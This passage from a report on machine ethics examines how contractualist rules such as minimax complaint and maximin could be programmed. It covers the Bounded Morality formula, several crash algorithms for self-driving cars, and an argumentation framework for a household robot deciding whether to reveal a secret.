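| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 |

Two of B's level 2 complaints balance A's strongest complaint, which leaves B with one level 2 complaint. Either A's two level 3 complaints or its four level 4 complaints would balance that one exactly. If the program uses the level 3 complaints, A has only its level 4 complaints left, and B's twenty minor complaints outweigh them, so B wins. If it uses the level 4 complaints, A still has its level 3 complaints, and none of B's remaining complaints are relevant to them, so A wins.

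Van Gils suggests three options: always matching with the strongest available complaints, matching in whatever way favours the person with the strongest complaint overall, or letting the rescuer help either group. A programmer has to choose one, and the choice determines who gets help.

### How the baseline changes the choice

The formula for c_i(a) measures each person's complaint from their best option, so the choice can depend on which other options are available. In an invented example, two people have welfare scores of (10, 4) under A, (5, 8) under B, and (0, 12) under C.

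| Option | Welfare | Complaints if only A and B are available | Complaints if C is also available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 8) |
| B | (5, 8) | (5, 0) | (5, 4) |
| C | (0, 12) | | (10, 0) |

When only A and B are available, minimax complaint picks A, because the strongest complaint is 4 against A and 5 against B. When C is also available, the strongest complaints are 8 against A, 5 against B and 10 against C, so the rule picks B. The choice switches from A to B even though neither option has changed and C does worst.

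Rüger treats minimising the strongest complaint as equivalent to satisfying the strongest claim. They are equivalent when there are only two options, but here they can favour different options. The first person has up to 10 to gain and the second up to 8, so satisfying the strongest claim means choosing A, which the first person prefers.

Decision theorists know the same problem from minimax regret, a rule associated with Leonard Savage. According to lecture slides from the University of Milan, the rule compares each option with the best one available in each possible scenario, then judges the option by its largest shortfall. Replacing scenarios with people gives minimax complaint. *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance*, from the University of Washington, includes an exercise to show that minimax regret violates Chernoff's condition, which requires that an option worth choosing remain so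 when other options are removed.

Once C is possible, the second person gives up 8 under A instead of 4, which is one defence of the switch to B. But C would leave the first person with nothing, and it is doubtful that people can reasonably measure their losses against an option that treats someone else so badly. This dependence on which options are available is also a practical problem for a machine that generates its own options. A route planner could change its choice between two good routes just because it had listed a third that it would never take.

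The full sum avoids this. Each person's best score is the same whichever option the machine is assessing, so the option with the smallest total complaint always has the largest total welfare. A wins with a total welfare of 14 against 13 for B, and still wins when C is added with 12. But the rule is then utilitarian, unless the programmer gives some complaints extra weight.

Comparing options two at a time would also restore A as the choice, since it beats both B and C, but pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, as they did with Otsuka's pills. Van Gils thinks no version of the relevance view works with more than two groups. He urges contractualists to prefer an approach that works with any number of groups, even though this means giving up Scanlon's verdict on Jones.

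Rüger's own rule, which puts a much stronger individual claim ahead of the best outcome, also has a problem when there are three options. Suppose a rescuer can save Ann's life and Bob's finger, or Carl's life, or a great many other people's fingers. The rule selects the first option over either alternative alone. But when all three are available, Ann and Carl have equally much at stake, so neither has priority, and the rule selects the best outcome, which is saving the many fingers. Rüger suggests first removing every option that satisfies no claim close in strength to the strongest one. This removes the option of saving the many fingers, and the rule then selects saving Ann's life and Bob's finger.

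### Protecting the worst off

A programmer might prefer a fixed baseline, so that adding an option never changes anyone's complaint. Suppose she measures each person's complaint as how far their welfare falls below a score of 100. The person with the lowest welfare then always has the strongest complaint, so minimising the strongest complaint means making the worst-off person as well off as possible. This rule is maximin welfare, which can conflict with minimax complaint.

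In another original example, two people score (10, 90) under option X and (12, 20) under option Y. Maximin welfare picks Y, because the worst-off person has 12 instead of 10. But her complaint against X is only 2, while the other person's complaint against Y is 70, so minimax complaint picks X. A contractualist can give extra weight to the first person's complaint because she is badly off, but the weight would have to exceed 35 to change the result.

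The rules also differ in how they treat people whom the choice does not affect. Suppose a third person scores 1 under both options. The lowest score is then 1 under both, so maximin welfare gives a tie unless the program also compares the next-worst-off. Under minimax complaint, the third person has no complaint and so does not affect the result. Rüger discusses separability, the principle that a choice between two distributions should not depend on people who fare equally well under both. Egalitarians may reject it, but a machine would be of little use if it stopped distinguishing between X and Y because of somebody it could not help.

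### The formula in Bounded Morality

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat ethical theories as ways of reasoning with limited computing power. An agent can represent more people and relationships, which they call breadth, or predict consequences further ahead, which they call depth, but a fixed budget forces it to trade one for the other. For contractualism, the agent gives each plan the value

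min over v of Σ γ^t U_v(s(t)), summed from t = 0 to H,

and chooses the plan with the highest value. Here v is a person or other entity that the agent represents, U_v is that entity's welfare in state s(t), H is how far ahead the agent looks, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later welfare count for less.

Kanwal and colleagues note that people often model contractualism by the strongest reasonable objection, but their own formula is maximin welfare over time. If X and Y each last for a single period, the formula gives them values of 10 and 12, so the agent picks Y even though the objection to Y is much stronger. Changing the discount or looking further ahead would not fix this, because U_v depends only on the state a plan produces, whereas a complaint also depends on what the person would have had under other plans.

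To repair the formula, let W_v(p) be entity v's discounted welfare under plan p. The agent should then minimise

max over v of [max over q of W_v(q) − W_v(p)].

This requires knowing how well each person could have fared. An agent that evaluates every plan already has that information, but one that searches selectively may need a separate search for each person. The repaired rule would also depend on which plans are available, just as the choice between A and B depended on C.

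The formula correctly adds up welfare within one life, which Scanlon allows. Discounting is harder to defend. If γ is 0.9, a harm of 100 ten steps from now counts for about 35, so the agent would prefer it to a harm of 40 now. Van Gils accepts John Broome's argument against discounting well-being in this way. But Kanwal and colleagues use the same discount for their ideal agent and for utilitarianism, so the fault is not limited to their treatment of contractualism.

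They also pair contractualism with low breadth because, they say, it suits a few people whose objections need close study. An agent can reduce breadth by merging people into groups, but the minimum then ranges over groups instead of individuals. Suppose one person scores 2 and nine others score 10 each. If the agent merges them into one group with an average score of 9.2, the minimum no longer reflects the score of 2. Scanlon's test requires a justification to the person with that score in particular, so a contractualist cannot treat this loss of detail as harmless.

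Finally, Kanwal and colleagues judge each theory by its regret, which is how far its choices fall short of those of an ideal agent. That agent maximises a discounted total of welfare, which can include terms for relationships. In the earlier example, 100 million viewers each lose 0.01 if Jones is rescued, and his pain has a score of 20. If total welfare is just the sum of individual welfare and nothing is discounted, rescuing him produces a regret of 999,980. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any ethical theory, but by this measure rescuing Jones is an error, and Scanlon designed his theory to explain why we should rescue him.

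They call their formulas schematic and their picture of the theories a caricature, and they do not offer the formulas as ready-made rules for machines. The simplification may be acceptable for their purpose, which is to compare styles of reasoning, but a machine programmed with the formula would not be contractualist.

### What the programmer has to supply

All of these rules need information, sometimes a lot of it, that they cannot produce. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) describes Jeremy, an early machine-ethics program made by Anderson and colleagues. The user enters the available actions, the people they affect, and rough estimates of how much pleasure each person would get and how likely that is. Jeremy then calculates and returns the action with the greatest net pleasure. Replacing that calculation with minimax complaint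 would take a few lines of code, but the user would still have to enter the same information.

Someone has to decide who is affected. Rautenbach and Keet model four moral theories, none of them contractualist, and enter by hand whose interests each one covers, such as humans for utilitarianism and all life for their version of divine command theory. A contractualist program needs a similar entry for animals and future people. Leaving out one person changes the full sum of complaints only by the strength of hers, but it can overturn a minimax verdict if hers was the strongest. For the same reason, one person who exaggerates her complaint can decide a minimax verdict.

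The strengths of different people's complaints must also be comparable, so if a program calculates complaints from welfare scores, one point must mean the same amount of welfare for everyone. A score of 10 need not mean the same level of welfare for everyone, although maximin welfare does require this. Suppose the first person's scores under X and Y should have been 20 points higher. Her complaint against X is still 2, so minimax complaint still picks X, but the lowest scores are now 30 and 20, so maximin welfare switches to X. If her scores should instead have been 40 times as high, her complaint against X is 80 and minimax complaint switches to Y. The circularity worry also applies here, because the people who set the scores may choose ones that give the answer they already think is right. If outcomes are uncertain, the programmer also has to decide whether to average complaints before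 or after finding the strongest.

None of the rules tests whether the set of options leaves out a better one, such as calling for help so that nobody has to lose anything. If only two bad options are listed, minimax complaint will choose the less objectionable one.

The programmer can apply the rules to single acts or to principles, and the example of the amusing practice with its repeated small harms showed that the two can get different verdicts. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short cut past a bedroom window. To test a policy of taking it, rather than a single trip, the program would have to predict how often the situation will arise and whether the robot will keep disturbing the same sleeper. The programmer would also have to decide how general a principle to test, since principles about this window, short cuts and noise at night can all cover the same trip and may give different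 results.

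## Collision rules for self-driving cars

When a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash, what it does may determine who is killed. Between 2017 and 2020, several philosophers and engineers wrote rules for such crashes. Some of them drew on theories of agreement, although none of their rules exactly matches Scanlon's test.

### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben asked which manoeuvre a self-interested person would accept behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the people in the crash she was. He assumed, as Rawls did, that she would use maximin. The algorithm has five steps:

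1. List the people at risk and the manoeuvres open to the car.
2. Estimate each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre.
3. Find the lowest probability under each manoeuvre.
4. Choose the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest.
5. If there is a tie, remove the tied values and compare the lowest that remain. If nothing is left to separate the manoeuvres, choose at random.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) applies these steps to a car whose path is suddenly blocked by four pedestrians. The car can either brake, which will not stop it in time, or swerve into a wall.

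| | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The algorithm selects braking, although this will probably kill four people instead of one. If the 0.05 and the 0.01 were swapped, it would select swerving. A difference of four percentage points therefore determines the choice, and cars are unlikely to estimate anyone's chances that precisely.

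Leben answered the complaint that this is counterintuitive by saying that people who did not know who they would be might favour maximin, and that any rule a machine follows consistently will sometimes give strange results. He also considered the objection that his rule rewards people for being vulnerable, since it protects whoever has the lowest chance of survival. He thought such crashes too rare to make anyone stop wearing a seat belt.

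Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the use of simplified crashes like this one, but he had earlier rejected Leben's way of resolving them. Rawls's parties behind the veil share out primary goods, which people need whatever their aims. One of Keeling's objections is that, although survival is a primary good, a probability of survival is not obviously one. If it isn't, the parties are choosing between gambles, and they may have less reason to be as cautious as Rawls supposed.

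He also appeals to the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice between gambles. One of these axioms implies that a small enough chance of something terrible can be worth taking for something good, which maximin never allows. Suppose one manoeuvre gives ninety-nine people a 99% chance of survival and one person a 1% chance, while another gives all hundred people a 2% chance. Leben's algorithm picks the second, so on average about ninety-eight people die instead of two. It is very hard to believe that a self-interested person who could be any of the hundred would choose a 2% chance of survival over a 98% chance.

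### Leben's change of mind about ties

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) kept the general approach but revised the fifth step. His earlier procedure, which he now called Maximin+, removed every copy of a tied value, while the new one, Leximin, removes only one copy from each list.

This change lets the number of people at risk affect the decision. Suppose four pedestrians have a 5% chance of survival if the car brakes, one passenger has a 5% chance if it swerves, and everyone else has a 99% chance in each case. Under Maximin+, the program removes all the 5% values, finds only 99% values on both lists, and chooses at random, much as Taurek would have tossed a coin. Under Leximin, it removes one 5% value from each list. This leaves three 5% values for braking and only 99% values for swerving, so the car swerves.

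Leben defends the change by citing Scanlon's tie-breaking argument, the most contractualist part of the proposal. But the argument applies only when the estimates match exactly. In the original example they are 0.05 and 0.01, so the program chooses the option with the higher estimate without considering the other three pedestrians.

The result also depends on uncertainty about who would survive a collision. If it were certain that whoever the car hit would die and everyone else would live, the lowest value would be 0 for both manoeuvres, and under Leximin the car would save the four pedestrians. In the original example, the four probably die only because the passenger's death is slightly more certain than theirs. The example of the hostages in opaque boxes raised a similar difficulty for contractualists who measure complaints by people's prospects.

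Leben's book also applies the idea to ordinary steering. For each path the car might take, the program scores the risk of harm to each person from the relative speed and angle of the collision, the person's protection, and physical facts such as age and size. If a path scores 10 for the passenger and 80 for a cyclist, a utilitarian program gives the path 90, a selfish one 10, and Leben's 80, which is the score of the person worst affected. The car then moves like a marble on a rubber sheet that slopes down towards its destination and rises around each hazard, most steeply around the worst ones.

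Leben accepts that a strong enough pull towards the destination could overcome the push away from harm. A contractualist can agree that a passenger's interest in getting somewhere justifies some risk to cyclists, but would want the balance to depend on what each of them stands to lose, which the model does not guarantee.

### Claims, valences and moral profiles

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes the Ethical Valence Theory, which sounds much closer to Scanlon. Every road user has a claim on how the car behaves, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury she faces. The program measures the injury by multiplying the change in her speed on impact by a factor for her vulnerability. An injury counts as severe above a certain change in speed, which for a pedestrian is 6.94 metres per second.

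Each road user also has a valence, a rank for how acceptable the public would find it to protect her. One sample ranking, based on studies of public attitudes, puts young pedestrians first and adult passengers last. Finally, a moral profile settles conflicts between the car's occupants and everyone else. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless doing so puts its own occupants at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its occupants unless doing so puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. The program uses these rules only when every available action would endanger somebody or break a traffic law.

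Evans and colleagues simulated a car that must hit another vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall:

| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 metres per second | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the altruistic car hits the pedestrian because all three collisions would be severe, and its occupants take priority when every option is severe.

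Evans and colleagues adopt both of Scanlon's restrictions, so the car may not add claims together or weigh impersonal value. But they say their procedure departs from contractualist deliberation, because the car compares claims directly and applies whichever profile its designers have installed, rather than testing principles itself. The designers are supposed to have tested the profile beforehand, though Evans and colleagues admit that it might not pass Scanlon's test. They describe the result as a form of act consequentialism with contractualist constraints.

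Leaving the test to the designers is acceptable in itself, since people also follow principles without retesting them each time. But neither profile seems likely to pass. In the faster crash, the pedestrian's expected harm is 12.57 if the car steers towards her and at least 1.57 otherwise, which gives her a complaint of about 11.0. The occupants' expected harm is 12.64 if the car steers towards the wall and 2.46 if it steers towards her, so their complaint against hitting the wall is about 10.2. Minimax complaint therefore favours the wall, though so narrowly that better estimates could reverse the result. Maximin favours hitting the pedestrian by an even smaller margin, 12.57 to 12.64. Under risk-averse altruism, the car makes neither comparison, and once every collision is severe, it ignores how badly she will be hurt.

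Valences are even harder to justify to the people who rank low. An elderly passenger who dies because the public prefers to save the young can ask why that preference should weaken her claim. Evans and colleagues recognise the problem, and note that a German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Public opinion may not support such rankings anyway. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a British charity, reports that workshops and surveys found broad support for protecting all road users equally.

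The ranking also makes the number of people matter again, because when the program compares groups, it favours the one with more members in a high category. The car may therefore count people when deciding whose claims come first, even though it may not add up their claims.

### People who are not already in danger

Leben's chooser is extremely cautious. If she had an equal chance of being any of the five people in his example and wanted only to maximise her chance of survival, she would prefer the car to swerve, which would give her a 79% chance instead of 24%. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made a similar argument in 2017 and concluded that every car should minimise total harm.

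In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) set out the argument that self-interest supports a compulsory harm-minimising setting, before attacking it. The argument is that if people could choose their own car's settings, each would do better with a car that prioritised their own safety, whatever everyone else chose. But everyone would be less safe if all cars did this than if all cars minimised harm, so self-interested people should want a compulsory setting. Since nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future crash, they should each choose the setting that harms the fewest people, because it gives them the best chance of avoiding harm.

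Hübner and White object that Gogoll and Müller's reasoning would also support John Harris's survival lottery, in which doctors kill randomly chosen healthy people whenever their organs would save two or more patients. Everybody's chances of survival would improve, but most of us think the scheme is monstrous. They think the argument goes wrong in the same way, because it treats people already caught up in a crash like people who are not. A car should not drive into a café to save more people on the road, even if everyone was equally likely to have been sitting there.

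Hübner and White offer two ways of distinguishing involved from uninvolved people. The first follows Foot, who held that a person's right not to be harmed is stronger than another person's right to be helped. On this reading, people who would be unaffected if the car took no action are uninvolved. The second follows Thomson's idea that people's claims depend on their circumstances. On this reading, people are uninvolved if they had good reason to think they were safe, had not chosen to enter traffic, or gain nothing from self-driving cars. Hübner and White would still have the car minimise harm among people who are involved.

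The two readings give opposite answers in Leben's example. If braking counts as taking no action, the passenger would be unharmed without intervention, so on the first reading the car may not kill her by swerving. On the second reading, everyone is involved, because the passenger chose to travel by car and benefits from it, and the pedestrians have stepped into the road. The car should therefore swerve to save the four. Hübner and White deliberately leave open which reading is better, but a programmer would have to choose.

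They claim that contractarian approaches in general cannot accommodate this distinction. That is true if the chooser cares only about her odds of survival. It is less clearly true of Scanlon's theory, because someone in a café can object that a rule permitting cars to swerve into it would leave her nowhere safe to sit, and that she gets none of the benefit of the journey. These are generic reasons, and they make her complaint stronger than that of a driver who faces the same injury. As with transplants, it is hard to show that her complaint is strong enough to prevail against several deaths.

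### Whether trolley cases help designers

Most of these arguments start from a single crash with a few known outcomes. John Basl and Jeff Behrends, among others, deny that verdicts about such crashes translate into design choices for a whole fleet. Hübner and White report related objections by Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who point out that trolley cases leave out legal and moral responsibility and assume that we know the outcome of each option. Designers also have to decide in advance, with other people, and for many situations at once.

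Franziska Poszler, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, says in a statement on Presseportal that looking only to traditional ethical theories led to a dead end, because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle. Her group's framework instead compares the risks of many possible manoeuvres.

Keeling rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including one he calls the Not Going to Happen Argument. Leben notes that American drivers had about one fatal crash per 100 million miles in 2014, so a fleet ten times safer would still have around 3,000 a year over the same distance. Leben agrees that true dilemmas will be rare, but thinks extreme cases can guide small adjustments, such as whether a car moves slightly towards a cyclist or a lorry as it slows down. He compares this to teaching medical students about unusual refusals of treatment so that they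 learn how to treat ordinary patients.

That comparison works only if the principle that settles the extreme case also suits the ordinary one. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) makes a more modest use of trolley cases, which he likens to laboratory experiments. Like Thomson, he compares pairs of cases, and he asks what could justify allowing someone to divert a trolley towards one person but not allowing a car to swerve towards one. Anyone who defends Hübner and White's first reading must answer this question, since that reading would forbid a bystander to divert the trolley. A designer can use such comparisons to test her reasons, but they don't determine what she should program.

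### Complaints against a policy

The same rule can give the opposite verdict when it is applied to a policy instead of a single crash. Suppose a region has a million people who only ride in self-driving cars and a million who only walk, and that Leben's dilemma occurs once a year. Each year, one of the million riders and four of the million walkers then face it. The table shows each person's resulting annual risk of death, in chances per million.

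| | Cars always brake | Cars always swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Each rider | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Each walker | 3.80 | 0.04 |

In the single crash, Leben's algorithm favours braking because the passenger has the lowest chance of survival. Maximin applied to the yearly risks favours swerving, because the worst-off person is a walker who faces a risk of 3.80. Minimax complaint also switches from braking to swerving. In the crash, on the scale where death scores 100, the passenger's complaint against swerving is 98 and each pedestrian's complaint against braking is 94. When complaints against the policies are measured as extra risk of death, a walker's complaint against braking is 3.76 and a rider's complaint against swerving is 0.98.

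*Towards Just AI Systems* identifies a similar problem in attempts to build Rawls's principles into software. A system can give the worst-off person the best possible outcome in each decision without doing so overall. A car that follows Leben's rule in every crash can therefore leave pedestrians with a much greater risk than anyone needs to bear.

Oddly, the policy test also makes each person's complaint weaker when a danger is spread over more people, even if nobody is saved. If twenty million people walked and the dilemma still occurred once a year, each walker's risk would be only 0.19 in a million if cars always braked. The rider's complaint would then be the strongest, so the cars should brake, even though four pedestrians would probably still die each time instead of one passenger.

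Judging policies means considering effects that cannot be seen in a single crash. A car choosing between two motorcyclists might do least harm by hitting the one with a helmet. If all cars did this, riders would have a reason not to wear helmets. On Scanlon's test, this effect counts against a principle of hitting the better-protected rider. A policy also affects people who never have an accident, such as a parent who will not let her child walk to school.

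If a collision policy gave everyone fair prospects beforehand, it remains unclear whether the people in a crash can still complain. Under Frick's decomposition test, a human driver who swerves into a wall to follow the policy must be able to justify that action to her passenger at that moment. When a self-driving car swerves, no person acts at that moment, and the last voluntary action may have been installing the software months earlier. The policy could then pass the test just because a machine has replaced the driver, even though the passenger faces the same crash.

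## Agents that weigh reasons by formal argument

The collision programs measure people's complaints by injuries or chances of survival, but people can object to a robot in their home for other reasons. Someone may object if it tells their partner a secret, even though nobody gets hurt, but not if they gave it permission beforehand. A score can record how strongly a person objects, but not the conditions under which they are entitled to object.

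Marcos-Vidal and colleagues try to represent both in their Contractualist Argumentation Framework. The program builds arguments for and against an action, each resting on one person's reason, and determines which survive. They present this as virtual bargaining, or working out what the affected people would agree to if they could negotiate.

### Building arguments and settling conflicts

The framework uses ASPIC+, a general system for reasoning with conflicting arguments. Suppose a cleaning robot has to work out whether Ana is at home. The programmer divides the robot's starting information into axioms, which no argument may challenge, and ordinary premises, which are open to challenge. The robot draws conclusions from this information using strict rules, which guarantee their conclusions, and defeasible rules, which only support them. It can build an argument that Ana is out from the ordinary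 premise that her calendar shows her at work and the defeasible rule that people are usually where their calendars show them to be.

Another argument can attack this one in three ways:

- An undermining attack contradicts an ordinary premise. The robot read last week's page, so the calendar does not show Ana at work today.
- A rebutting attack contradicts a conclusion. Ana's shoes are by the door, so she is at home.
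- An undercutting attack denies that a rule applies. Today is a public holiday, so the calendar is a poor guide, wherever Ana may be.

The programmer can also rank arguments. An undermining or rebutting attack fails if the attacking argument ranks below its target, but an undercutting attack always succeeds. A successful attack is called a defeat. Two arguments of equal rank with opposite conclusions defeat each other.

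The program calculates the grounded extension to determine which arguments to accept. It first accepts every argument that nothing defeats and discards whatever those arguments defeat. It then accepts any argument whose defeaters have all been discarded, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. If the arguments from the calendar and the shoes rank equally and no other argument affects them, the program accepts neither and draws no conclusion about where Ana is.

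### Which reasons a person may raise

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues want the program to argue only about moral reasons, so they recommend entering the facts as axioms. For each person i, value v and proposition p, the program has a weight w_i(v, p), which represents how strongly i thinks p promotes or violates that value. It also has a threshold t_i(v) for each person and value. A person's reason becomes a premise only if

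w_i(v, p) ≥ t_i(v).

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues adapted the weights and thresholds from an earlier system by Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, which builds a separate set of arguments for each person and accepts only those that survive in every set. They think this is too cautious for moral decisions. If a car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched, the owner has a weak argument against swerving, so the earlier system might support neither action. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues instead put everyone's reasons into one set, where the pedestrian's can defeat the owner's.

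Each argument normally contains one reason belonging to one person, and concludes for or against the action. Its last rule has the same weight as that reason. When two arguments reach opposite conclusions, the program compares only the weights of their last rules, however many arguments each side has. No rule may use the verdict as a premise, because the program could then reason in a circle from the fact that it will act to the conclusion that it should.

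The axioms help determine whether a particular person can raise a given reason. If an action injures one person, a second person cannot object to that injury on her own behalf, however much she cares about well-being. This follows Scanlon's requirement that complaints be personal. But Scanlon would let her object to her own distress, as a viewer might on learning about Jones, so the programmer would need a separate rule for distress.

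The weights are further from Scanlon's theory. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues treat values such as privacy as generic because anyone can appeal to them, but each person's weights reflect her own view of how much is at stake. Someone who thinks too little of her own interests will have low weights, and the program may discard her reasons or let other reasons outweigh them, even though Scanlon's test was supposed to protect her. Giving everyone in the same position the same weight would fit his theory better.

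### The secret cigarette

The paper's example is a household robot that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. Another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, is talking to the robot, which must decide whether to tell them about the cigarette. The table shows the weights the two people give to the information. Every threshold is 2.

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

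The partner's privacy reason falls below the threshold, so the program discards it. The smoker owns the information, the partner would receive it, and the smoker has not consented. These facts are axioms, and the program combines them with four rules:

1. Anyone who owns the information and is not the person receiving it has a privacy concern.
2. If someone has a privacy concern and a strong enough privacy reason, the robot should not disclose.
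3. If the owner has consented, rule 2 does not apply to them.
4. If the person receiving the information has a strong enough autonomy reason, the robot should disclose, because the information would help them to make better-informed choices.

The first two rules produce an argument for silence, with a weight of 3. The fourth produces an argument for disclosure on the partner's behalf, with a weight of 2. The smoker's autonomy reason also passes the threshold, but it produces no argument because the smoker is not receiving anything. The argument for silence defeats the argument for disclosure, so the robot keeps the secret.

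Changing one detail at a time shows how much each part of the program contributes. These variations are original to this report.

| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The smoker has consented | Disclose | Rule 3 undercuts the argument for silence |
| The partner's autonomy weight is 3 | None | The two arguments defeat each other |
| Smoke aggravates the partner's asthma, with a health weight of 4 | Disclose | 4 defeats 3 |
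| The partner has a second reason for disclosure, also with a weight of 2 | Stay silent | 3 defeats each 2 separately |
| The smoker's privacy threshold is 4 | Disclose | The smoker's reason never enters |

Formal argument handles consent well because consent cancels the smoker's complaint entirely, whatever its weight. A program that only compared scores would need someone to change the score by hand.

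The row with a second reason is harder to defend. Both reasons belong to the partner, and Scanlon allows different burdens within one person's life to add up. The framework cannot add them up, because each argument has one reason and the program compares arguments separately. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues leave arguments with several moral reasons to future work. Handling such arguments would require more than a ranking, since ranking 3 above 2 does not determine whether two reasons of weight 2 together outweigh one of weight 3.

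The last row shows that a threshold can decide the case before any reasons are compared. The smoker's reason is still heavier than the partner's, but the program leaves it out because the smoker has a high tolerance for intrusions on privacy. Partial aggregation also excludes minor complaints, but only when a much more serious complaint competes with them. The framework applies its thresholds regardless of the competing reasons. If Ana mildly dislikes the robot leaving the radio on and nobody wants it on, her objection can still fall below her threshold, leaving the program with no argument for turning it off.

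### More than two people

The paper works through a conflict between two people, but the same rules give clear results for larger groups, as in the following extension, which is original to this report. Suppose a robot steers the rescue boat and must go either to a lone man or to a group. The weights are the scores on the harm scale, and all of them pass their thresholds.

If the lone man faces death and each person in the group faces paralysis, his argument has a weight of 100 and each of theirs has a weight of 60. His argument defeats each of theirs, and none of theirs defeats his. The robot therefore saves him however large the group is, as it would under minimax complaint.

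Once the program has dealt with exceptions such as consent, the side with the heaviest single argument always wins, because that argument defeats every argument on the other side and none of them can defeat it. A programmer could replace this stage with a comparison of two numbers. Formal argumentation is useful mainly for the earlier stage of settling who may object and on what conditions, and for recording the steps that led to the verdict.

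Now suppose that everyone faces death and that there are five people in the group. The lone man's argument and the group's five arguments each have a weight of 100. His argument defeats each of theirs and each of theirs defeats his, so every argument has a defeater and the grounded extension contains none of them. The program therefore gives no verdict, and if the robot moves only when it has one, all six people drown.

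The tie-breaking argument implies that the robot should save the five, but ASPIC+ cannot represent that argument. Once one person's complaint has balanced another's, it should stop counting against the rest, but in ASPIC+ the lone man's argument can defeat all five opposing arguments at once.

The program could instead accept arguments less cautiously, by looking for every maximal set of arguments that has no internal conflict and defeats each argument that defeats one of its members. There are two such sets, one containing the lone man's argument and the other containing all five arguments for the group. The robot could treat both rescues as permissible, which is close to Anscombe's view, but the method does not favour the larger set. To make the robot save the five, a programmer would have to add a separate step that pairs off equal arguments before the program compares the rest.

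Marcos-Vidal and colleagues deliberately ignore the number of arguments because they take contractualism to forbid adding up reasons. Scanlon held that position in 1998 but has since given up the complete ban. Ignoring the number also leads to deadlocks, which would be common with a coarse scale. If two opposing reasons are each equally likely to have a weight of 2 or 3, half of such conflicts end without a verdict.

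### Where the weights come from

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the outcome by misreporting how much they care. If the partner claims an autonomy weight of 4, the robot reveals the secret unless the smoker claims 5. In practice, they expect designers to assign the weights or a program to infer them from the context. Either method would give people less to gain by exaggerating, and designers could assign the same weight to anyone in a given position, as Scanlon's generic reasons require. But designers would then have to decide how much a secret cigarette matters compared with a partner's wish to know about it.

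Marcos-Vidal and colleagues also admit that they have no formal account of how an argument's strength relates to reasonable rejection. The program can calculate that 3 is greater than 2, but something still has to show that the smoker's objection is reasonable and that the partner's is not strong enough to override it. Some of this depends on the program's rules. They say that all the moral content is in the premises about people's values, but the rule that consent cancels a privacy complaint is itself a moral principle. Most people would accept that rule in this case, but they might disagree about whether someone who consented last year can withdraw consent today, and the program would follow whichever rule its designer had written.

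The program reaches its verdict in one step, whereas people who negotiate can answer each other and change their minds. The smoker might agree to tell the partner by the end of the week, which would satisfy both of them better than either verdict. The program compares disclosing with not disclosing, so it would consider this compromise only if someone entered it as an action.

Reasoning in ASPIC+ is also computationally hard in general. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggest that a language model could write only the arguments a situation requires, though they have not yet analysed how much computation this would save. The language model would have to identify every serious complaint, because leaving one out could reverse the verdict. The framework is also limited to the values its designers included. In the cigarette case, for example, neither privacy nor autonomy quite covers the damage secrecy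 may do to the couple's trust in each other.

### One disclosure or a general policy

When the robot keeps the secret, it cannot give the partner a full explanation, because saying that the smoker's privacy outweighed the partner's interest in knowing would reveal that there was something to know. It could instead state the principle that it never passes on what residents do in private unless they agree or somebody's health is at risk. The partner can judge this principle without learning about the cigarette.

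Scanlon's test applies to principles, but the framework assesses a single act. A principle that let household robots report what they saw would affect everyone who lived with one. People would have reason to object that they could never be unobserved at home, even if they had little to hide. The complaint about one cigarette does not include this burden.

The thresholds widen the difference. Suppose a robot tells Ana's flatmate what she ate, when she went to bed and who telephoned, and each disclosure has a privacy weight of 1. With a threshold of 2, Ana has no argument against any of them. After a year she may have a serious complaint about constant surveillance, but the program has never compared that complaint with anything. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recognise that judging one action at a time misses the cumulative effect of a sequence.

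A programmer could partly repair this by letting the action under evaluation stand for a policy. The weights would then represent the burdens of living under the policy, and the axioms would refer to positions, such as the owner or receiver of information, instead of particular people. ASPIC+ would work the same way. But someone would have to predict how often robots would use the policy and compare it with several alternative policies, which is much harder than entering four weights for one conversation.

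### Norms between a robot and its users

The framework followed two earlier contractualist models from the same research group. In *Moral agents as relational systems*, Vidal (the same researcher as Marcos-Vidal), Marchesi and colleagues (2024) describe a Contract-Based model in which a machine has obligations to people under a social contract. To assess an action, the machine identifies the norms it would break and estimates how relevant each affected person considers them. Human feedback teaches it new norms and changes the relevance of existing ones for different social groups and types of relationship. The European Union funded this work, and *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, in the EU's CORDIS database of research results, lists the model as one of the project's six main expected results.

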